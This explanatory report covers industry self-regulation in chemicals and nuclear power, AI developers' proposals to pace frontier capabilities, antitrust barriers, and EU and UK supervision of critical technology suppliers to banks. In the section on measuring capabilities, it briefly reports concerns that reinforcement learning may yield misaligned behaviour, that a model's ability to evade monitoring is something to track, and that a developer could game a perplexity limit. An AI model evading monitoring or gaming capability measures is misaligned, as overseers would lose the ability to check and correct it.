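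The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would have made them look worse. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half during the period, and non-members began to improve faster after the programme started. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members.

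Barnett and King asked whether an accident at one company still hurt the others. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. The table shows how an average accident affected other firms in the same line of business over the following five days.

| Period | Change in other firms' share prices |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About −0.3% |
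| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About −1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Close to zero |

The industry's shared reputation became more fragile after Bhopal and recovered after 1989. Other changes around 1989 could have contributed to the recovery, though Barnett and King found no sign that people were forgetting Bhopal. The reputation recovered mainly because accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry. Members were no better protected from other firms' accidents than non-members were, so companies could benefit from the programme without joining it.

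### Reputation without safety

Together, the two studies suggest that an industry can repair its reputation without becoming cleaner. Barnett and King think communication explains this. Member companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency advice line. These efforts may have reassured people whether or not the plants had changed, but Barnett and King did not measure the efforts directly.

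Reassuring the public often costs less than preventing accidents. In the example with ten firms, the precaution costs each firm £4 million a year. If £1 million of publicity protected the industry's reputation just as well, the firms would do better to buy the publicity, and the accidents would continue.

King and Lenox also warn that a common code can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn from the differences. Once all the companies advertise membership in the same program, a careless company looks more like a careful one. It may also cite its membership in court as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Weak self-regulation can therefore make selection work less well than having no self-regulation.

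Later research on Responsible Care is less negative. In two papers published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that joining the programme increased a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% but reduced its accidents by about two-thirds. Both results would make sense if companies worked hardest on whatever threatened their shared reputation, since explosions make the news and routine emissions seldom do. Firms that rely on automation may likewise prevent outages, which every customer notices, while neglecting wrong decisions that go unseen.

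### What separates the two cases

King and Lenox point to several advantages that INPO had. It covered fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish a company that cheated. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* adds that successful programmes usually have impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care later moved in this direction, as the association disciplined some members and began to require outside audits.

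| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI developers | Firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | A few dozen | Up to about 180 members | A handful of leaders | Many thousands |
| Competition for customers | Weak | Strong | Very strong | Usually strong |
| Inspection by outsiders | Regular | None required | Some, mostly voluntary | Rare outside regulated trades |
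| Authority that can stop a careless firm | Strong | Not part of the programme | Patchy | Depends on the trade |
| Harm from a rival's accident | Severe | Moderate | Uncertain | Usually small |

The leading AI developers are few enough to watch one another, but they compete much harder than nuclear utilities did. A utility with its own territory could tell another how to run a reactor without losing any customers. An AI developer that shares its safety methods may also reveal how it makes its models better. AI developers also have no mutual insurer that bases premiums on safety grades, and several commercial insurers are trying to exclude AI losses.

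It is also unclear how far AI developers share a reputation. California suspended Cruise but not Waymo, so at least one regulator could tell a careless company from a careful one. That gives Waymo less reason to police its rivals. A catastrophe might quickly tie developers' reputations together, as Bhopal did for chemical companies.

Self-regulation looks less promising among most firms that only use AI. There are too many of them for chief executives to shame one another at a meeting, and customers often blame an outage on the supplier. Large buyers might do better. Barnett and King describe how big chemical companies could press their suppliers to follow Responsible Care because much of the industry's trade was between chemical companies. A bank that spends heavily on AI could similarly insist that its suppliers accept outside inspection.

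### What AI developers have proposed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It supports safety research, publishes guidance and helps its members exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Its founders did not give it inspectors or the power to punish members, so it began with even less authority than Responsible Care had.

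On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay describing a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and market pressure leads others to copy it. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then usually take more interest in it. This form of competition for caution works only because recruits can tell the companies apart.

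In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example also encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful systems, and considers the standards at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. Copying the most careful company helps little if that company is not careful enough.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in a six-week delay. Only that company would lose time, while any gain in safety would benefit everyone, including its competitors.

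Amodei therefore also wants Congress to pass laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The laws would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees, much as the NRC permanently stations inspectors at each nuclear plant. Amodei wants these laws to add to companies' liability in court, not replace it.

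National laws would leave foreign competitors free to go faster. In the running example, if firms with 90% of a market agreed to be cautious and the rest kept delegating, the outsiders' share would grow from 10% to about 19% after twenty years without a failure. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

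On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

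Such a limit needs a measure that all competitors can use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures despite the risk of helping competitors.

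Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures too, but found three faults with basing a limit on perplexity. One is that perplexity ignores *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped it first, even though it scored lower on Anthropic's general measure of ability (137 against 149).

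Kaplan's second complaint is that a developer could cheat by changing its training so that the perplexity figure looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. The last is that companies under such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

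INPO had an easier task than a similar body for AI would, because experienced operators could recognise a well-run plant when they visited one, while AI developers still disagree about what an inspector should measure.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals, so competitors who agree on a safety standard may not be allowed to enforce it. Both studies of Responsible Care mention antitrust law as a reason the trade association imposed so few penalties.

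An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and firms are not allowed to decide otherwise. An agreement between AI developers to slow down would face a similar objection.

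Courts and regulators have good reasons to be suspicious of industry self-regulation. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic pipes out of its code. They won the vote, but the Supreme Court later held that they were not immune from an antitrust lawsuit. Large AI companies could likewise write standards that only large companies could afford to meet. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The talk of antitrust made many people suspect ulterior motives, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

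The government could solve this by approving the cooperation. Amodei asked for an American antitrust waiver that month, though Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that Europe has no equivalent body to ask for one. Sharing warnings is probably legally safer than agreeing on limits. In 2014, American antitrust officials said that companies could generally exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking the law.

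Companies could also adopt the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. The legal risk should be lower without an agreement, but a company could then drop the limit whenever it fell behind, and the free-rider problem would return.

### When a common standard spreads a fault

A standard that every firm follows can itself cause shared failures. Kaplan fears that a limit on one stage of training would push all the leading developers towards reinforcement learning, and they could then all become more exposed to the same kind of fault. Kaplan reports evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A code that required the cheapest alignment methods would have a similar effect, because those methods share many weaknesses.

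Banking offers a precedent for shared failures among competitors. Before the 2008 crisis, American rules generally required a bank to hold $4 of its owners' money for every $100 it lent in ordinary mortgages, but only $1.60 for every $100 it held in top-rated securities made from mortgages. The rule gave every bank the same reason to prefer the securities. Many banks also bought them for other reasons, and when the ratings proved wrong, these banks took losses at the same time.

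An industry can reduce this danger by setting a standard for results instead of methods. For example, a trade association could require each member to show once a year that it can serve its customers for a day without its main AI supplier. One member might train its staff to do the work by hand, while another might keep an older system running or pay for a second supplier. They would all meet the standard, but a single fault would be less likely to stop them all.

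Most members could still pick the same backup supplier without knowing that the others had, and the association would then have moved the common weakness from the main system to the backup. It could guard against this by collecting the names of backup suppliers in confidence and warning members when too many depended on one.

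## Financial supervision of critical technology suppliers

Financial regulators already collect the names of the suppliers that banks depend on, and they have more power than a trade association to act on that information. Regulators in the European Union and Britain have recently begun to supervise some of these suppliers directly. A *critical third party* is a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once, though the legal name varies.

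### Why regulators turned to the suppliers

Regulators used to leave the oversight of suppliers mostly to the banks. Each bank had to check its own contracts and plan for a supplier's failure, and its regulator checked that it had done so. But a bank cannot see how many of its rivals use the same supplier, or whether two of its own suppliers rent space in the same data centre. Even a bank that found out could seldom do much, because few banks are big enough to make a cloud company change how it works, and leaving would not make the other banks any less dependent on the supplier.

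A risk can also be acceptable to each bank but not to the public. Suppose an outage has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost a bank £2 million. The expected loss is £100,000 a year, so the bank would reasonably decline to pay £500,000 a year for a backup. If only that bank has an outage, its customers can pay with another bank's card. If 200 banks have one on the same day, shops cannot take payments and employers cannot pay wages, and no bank includes that harm when it decides whether to buy a backup.

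The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for risks to the whole financial system. According to HM Treasury (2024), the committee began monitoring the risk from reliance on a few cloud companies and other suppliers in 2017. In 2021, it concluded that this reliance could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw the suppliers more directly.

### How the EU's act works

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It sets rules for how banks, insurers, investment firms and others manage their technology. It also lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly oversee critical suppliers.

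The process starts with the financial firms, which must each keep a register of their technology contracts. The authorities combine these registers to see which suppliers many firms share. They then apply four criteria, which Springlex's *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022) reproduces from the act:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and size of the firms it serves
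- how important those firms are to the rest of the financial system
- how much firms rely on the supplier for critical functions, including through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace the supplier

Including subcontractors matters for AI because a bank may use a model inside another company's software even if it has no contract with the model's developer.

A supplier that meets the criteria has six weeks to respond. Once the authorities designate it, oversight must start within a month, and the supplier must tell its financial customers. If it is based outside the EU, financial firms may use it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. A supplier that the authorities did not designate can apply for designation. *DORA oversight*, a guide from the insurance authority EIOPA, lists the application fee as €50,000.

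One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's *lead overseer*, depending on which kind of customer has the most assets in total. If a supplier's banking customers have €8 trillion, its insurance customers €3 trillion and its investment customers €1 trillion, the banking authority takes the lead. Staff from national regulators join the lead overseer in an examination team for that supplier.

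The lead overseer can demand information from the supplier, investigate and inspect it, and then recommend changes. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it will not. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer says so publicly. As a last resort, national regulators can then make financial firms suspend or stop using the service.

A supplier can be fined under the act for withholding information, obstructing an inspection or failing to report on its repairs, but not for rejecting a recommendation. The fine can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total. The only strong sanction for rejecting a recommendation is to take away the supplier's customers, which would be hard to do to a cloud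 company on which half the banks depended.

The overseer's powers are also weaker outside the EU, where it can inspect a site only if the supplier consents and the host country does not object. Several suppliers on the EU's list are European subsidiaries of American companies, and Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited.

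### The first year of incident reports

DORA also requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. Firms reported 3,383 for 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Firms attributed 29% of these incidents to third parties, which include other financial firms and infrastructure companies as well as technology suppliers.

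These figures count reports rather than separate failures. Groups of small banks often run on the same systems, so one failure can produce dozens of reports. The 29% therefore shows how much of the disruption came from outside the affected firm, but not how often suppliers failed.

A supplier list may cover little, as one of the largest failures of 2025 shows. On 27 February, a hardware fault stopped the main system for large euro payments for about ten hours and delayed some salaries and pensions. The euro area's central banks run that system, and DORA exempts suppliers already under the central banks' oversight.

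On 28 April, a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. The big banks' data centres kept running on backup generators, but many customers could not get online, branches had no power and card terminals stopped working. A bank that had paid for generators therefore could not serve many more customers than its rivals.

Most incidents did little harm. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, and only 30 affected more than a million transactions. About half of the reports gave costs of zero or less than €1,000, although the authorities suspect that some firms left out staff time. The report omits about 15% of the year's incidents because firms had not finished reporting on them. It does not yet show how many incidents began at designated suppliers, a number the authorities hope to track.

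### The British regime

Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury, the finance ministry, designate a supplier as critical if a failure or disruption of its services might "threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the U.K. financial system", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *U.K. Moves to Tighten Regulation of Financial Sector* (2025). The process usually begins with a regulator's recommendation and takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

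Three regulators then oversee the supplier jointly: the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Their rules, published in November 2024, took effect on 1 January 2025. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, published by Compare the Cloud, lists the main duties. A supplier must test how it would cope with severe scenarios, assess its own compliance, and report incidents in stages to the regulators and the affected firms. The regulators can also commission a review by outside experts. Unlike the EU's overseers, they can give a supplier binding orders, and they can restrict or ban its services to financial firms.

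The rules applied to nobody for 18 months, until the Treasury made its first designations on 10 July 2026. It named the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with effect from 13 July. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added five more firms on 17 November. BlackRock is on the list for technology it supplies to other investors. Bloomberg sells financial data, Broadridge processes trades, and Bottomline and Form3 handle payments.

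Form3 runs its payment service on several cloud providers at once, so it can keep working if one of them fails. A bank that uses Form3 gets some of the benefit of a second cloud provider without arranging one itself, but so does every rival that uses Form3.

| Kind of supplier | Designated in the EU, November 2025 | Designated in Britain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | The same four |
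| Data centres and telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion, Orange | None |
| Technology services and business software | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, SAP, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

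The EU column comes from the European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025). The two sets of regulators signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on suppliers they both oversee. There are now five such suppliers.

### Whether AI developers will join the lists

Neither regime has designated a specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December said such companies were likely to meet the EU's criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining.

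The British regime may already partly cover some AI services. Google develops leading models itself, and Microsoft and Amazon sell access to other companies' models through their clouds. But the regulators oversee only the services critical to the financial system, so Google's designation does not put all its AI work under their supervision.

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. In April, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that an AI provider could qualify for designation if its failure would threaten financial stability. She wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to use the most advanced AI in ways that put the whole system at risk, but that this could change rapidly.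 The committee later welcomed the designation of cloud providers and said that specific AI firms might also need to be designated, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

Waiting is partly justified, since the regulators' 2026 survey found that very few British firms gave AI agents broad autonomy. But a designation takes about six months, and firms can adopt a new model within weeks. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI.

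### American powers and international guidance

American regulators have had power over banks' suppliers for much longer. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires another company to do certain work, the bank's regulator can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises, without first designating the supplier. The act was written when banks sent out their bookkeeping, but regulators interpret it to include cloud computing. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon site in Virginia in 2019.

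Federal bank regulators jointly examine the largest suppliers and can share the results with the suppliers' client banks, but they do not publish a list of those suppliers. Since 2022, they have required suppliers to warn banks promptly of any serious disruption likely to last four hours or more.

The American power is older than the European ones but less suited to shared failure. It depends on individual banks' contracts with suppliers, and the act has no test for how many firms would stop together. It also doesn't cover services to insurers and securities firms, and Congress let the credit union regulator's similar power lapse at the end of 2001.

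The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, has published voluntary guidance for countries. Its 2023 toolkit suggests that firms keep registers of their suppliers and plan how to leave them, and that regulators use this information to find dependencies that affect the whole financial system. In 2024, the Board named reliance on a few AI suppliers as a risk to financial stability. In October 2025, it reported that most regulators were still in the early stages of monitoring how financial firms used AI. According to Breeden, the Board made sound practices for AI one of its priorities for 2026. None of this guidance limits how many firms may share a supplier.

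### What supervision does for careful banks

Supervising suppliers can make shared failures rarer and shorter. It also targets suppliers' own safety work, which competition may do the least to encourage. That is a good reason to supervise them, even if it doesn't affect which banks grow.

But a safer supplier protects every bank that uses it, including careless ones, so supervision can weaken selection for caution. In the running example, if supervision cut the risk of a shared failure from 5% to 3% a year, everyone would be safer, but delegating firms would do better than cautious ones in the long run. Shorter failures have a similar effect. If better recovery plans left delegating firms with 60% of their business after a failure, instead of 40%, cautious firms would do better only if failures happened at least once every 16 years or so.

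Official oversight might also draw more banks to the same suppliers. Suppose 40 of 100 banks use one large cloud company, the other 60 each use a different supplier, and every supplier has a 5% chance of failing in a year. Oversight then cuts the large company's risk to 3%, and 40 more banks move to it because they trust the regulators. The average number of banks that stop in a year falls from 5 to 3.4. But when the large company does fail, which is now rarer, it stops 80 banks at once instead of 40.

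There seems to be no evidence yet on whether banks respond to oversight this way. They have responded to official approval in the past, as when American capital rules made top-rated mortgage securities attractive to them before 2008. The AI companies' interest in joining the EU regime suggests that some suppliers expect to benefit from it, though they may only want to influence the rules or reassure customers who already ask about them.

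British regulators have tried to stop people from treating designation as an endorsement. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designation is not the same as authorisation. British rules also forbid suppliers to suggest that the regulators have endorsed them.

The regulators' main reply is that banks remain responsible for their own suppliers. Each bank must investigate a supplier before hiring it, manage the risks and plan for its failure. DORA requires firms to have and test exit plans for the services behind their critical functions. It also requires them to consider, before signing such a contract, whether they would depend too heavily on one supplier.

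These duties could help careful banks more than supervision of the suppliers does. If every bank has to pay for a tested fallback, careless banks can no longer undercut careful ones by going without it, even before any failure occurs. The benefit depends largely on whether regulators inspect the fallback itself or only the document that describes it.

An exit plan is also different from a fallback. Moving a bank's main systems to another cloud company can take years, so a bank with an excellent exit plan may still be unable to serve customers on the day of an outage. A bank that relies on an AI model has the same problem if the model becomes unavailable overnight, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026. British regulators recognise this difference by asking banks to plan for a "stressed exit" after a supplier fails as well as an orderly one.

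Neither regime deals well with AI systems that keep running but give wrong answers. Both aim mainly to keep services available and data secure. If twenty lenders use a model that approves bad loans, the supplier has had no outage and the lenders may have no incident to report. British banks have separate rules on checking their models, but each bank applies them to itself, so nobody looks for mistakes that the banks have in common. The Bank of England is working on part of this gap. Breeden describes work with regulators abroad to simulate when AI trading agents might all act alike and make a market shock worse.

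### Limits on sharing a supplier

Other policies would try to keep banks different from one another. The most direct would limit how much of its critical work a bank can give to one supplier. Regulators already set a similar limit on how much a bank can lend to one borrower, generally 25% of its core capital.

Such a limit would do little to strengthen selection for caution if every bank met it in the same way. Suppose all banks had to divide their work equally between at least two suppliers, and all of them chose the same two. If each supplier had an independent 5% chance of failing each year, there would be a 9.75% chance each year that at least one failed. Usually only one would fail, and every bank would lose half its service instead of all of it, but no bank would do better than its rivals. If instead half the banks relied entirely on one supplier and half on the other, the failure of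 one supplier would stop half the banks and leave the rest able to take their customers.

The limit would produce that second result only if it applied to a supplier's share of the whole market. Someone would then have to decide which banks could not use the supplier they preferred, and some of those banks might end up with a less reliable one. DORA's drafters rejected rigid caps because such caps might interfere with business and with firms' freedom to choose their contracts. No financial regulator seems to have tried a market-wide cap on technology suppliers, so there is no direct evidence of what one would do.

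### Charging banks for shared dependence

Regulators could let banks keep using a popular supplier but impose a capital charge, which would require them to fund themselves with more of their owners' money. For example, the charge could be proportional to the share of a bank's critical work that the supplier does, multiplied by the supplier's share of all banks' critical work. If a bank gave 80% of its critical work to a supplier that did half of all banks' critical work, the product would be 0.40. If it moved that work to a supplier with a tenth of the total, the product would be 0.08.

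This formula would reward a bank for being different, even if nobody at the bank checked what the systems did. To reward caution as well, regulators would have to lower the charge for banks that had shown in a test that they could work without the supplier. In the running example, if supervision had cut the risk of a shared failure to 3%, a charge that reduced the delegating firms' growth in ordinary years by just under 0.8 percentage points would make the two kinds of firm do equally well again.

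Banks must hold capital against operational failures, but the international formula depends mainly on a bank's income and, where regulators choose to include them, its past losses. The EU has chosen to leave out past losses, and Britain plans to do the same from January 2027. A long record of avoiding failures therefore does not reduce the capital an EU bank must hold under the formula.

The nearest evidence comes from the extra capital that the world's most important banks must hold. Regulators calculate it from a score that includes how hard the bank would be to replace. Markus Behn and colleagues found that some European banks shrank their activities at the end of the year, when regulators measured them, and expanded again afterwards. Banks therefore respond to such charges partly by changing what regulators measure. They could avoid a charge for shared suppliers in a similar way if they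 could move a contract to a subcontractor of the same cloud company. Extra capital would also help a bank survive a loss but would not restore its systems.

### Making it easier to switch

Portability rules make it easier for customers to change suppliers. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers leave. It generally limits the transition to 30 days, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027, cloud companies may no longer charge customers for switching.

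British competition officials found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched providers each year, so switching could become much more common. Evidence from other industries suggests that easier switching can lower prices. Brian Viard found that AT&T cut its profit margins after a 1993 change let American businesses keep their toll-free numbers when they switched phone companies. But a bank's software is much harder to move than a phone number, and lower prices would not necessarily mean fewer shared failures.

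Making it easier to switch suppliers could even increase concentration, because more banks might move to the market leader. It would help most if it lowered the cost of keeping a working second supplier. A careful bank would then give up less growth in ordinary years, so it could do better overall than less careful rivals even if failures were less frequent.

### Publishing how banks perform

Customers can choose a careful bank only if they know which banks are careful. The EU's incident figures are anonymous, so they do not help. In Britain, however, the FCA has required banks since 2018 to publish how many major incidents affect their current accounts. In 2025, the Treasury Committee also published outage records for nine large banks and building societies, which together had at least 803 hours of unplanned outages in just over two years.

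Customers respond when one bank visibly fails alone. About 80,000 left TSB in 2018 after it botched a move to a new computer system while its rivals' systems kept working. There seems to be no study of whether customers also respond to published incident counts, which mix minor faults with serious ones and do not measure the risk of future failures.

Research on restaurant hygiene grades suggests caution about expecting too much from public ratings. Los Angeles County made restaurants display their grades from 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. But Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the case in 2019, traced the apparent fall in illness to an earlier salmonella outbreak, and found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

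A more useful measure for banks might be how long each one took to restore payments in a standard test without its main supplier. Customers could compare the results before a failure, while they could still switch to a working bank, and careful banks could benefit from their fallback even in years without a failure. Regulators would have to run the test or watch it closely, because banks would have a strong reason to rehearse for it and neglect other kinds of failure. Regulators would also have to keep details that could help an attacker out of the published results.
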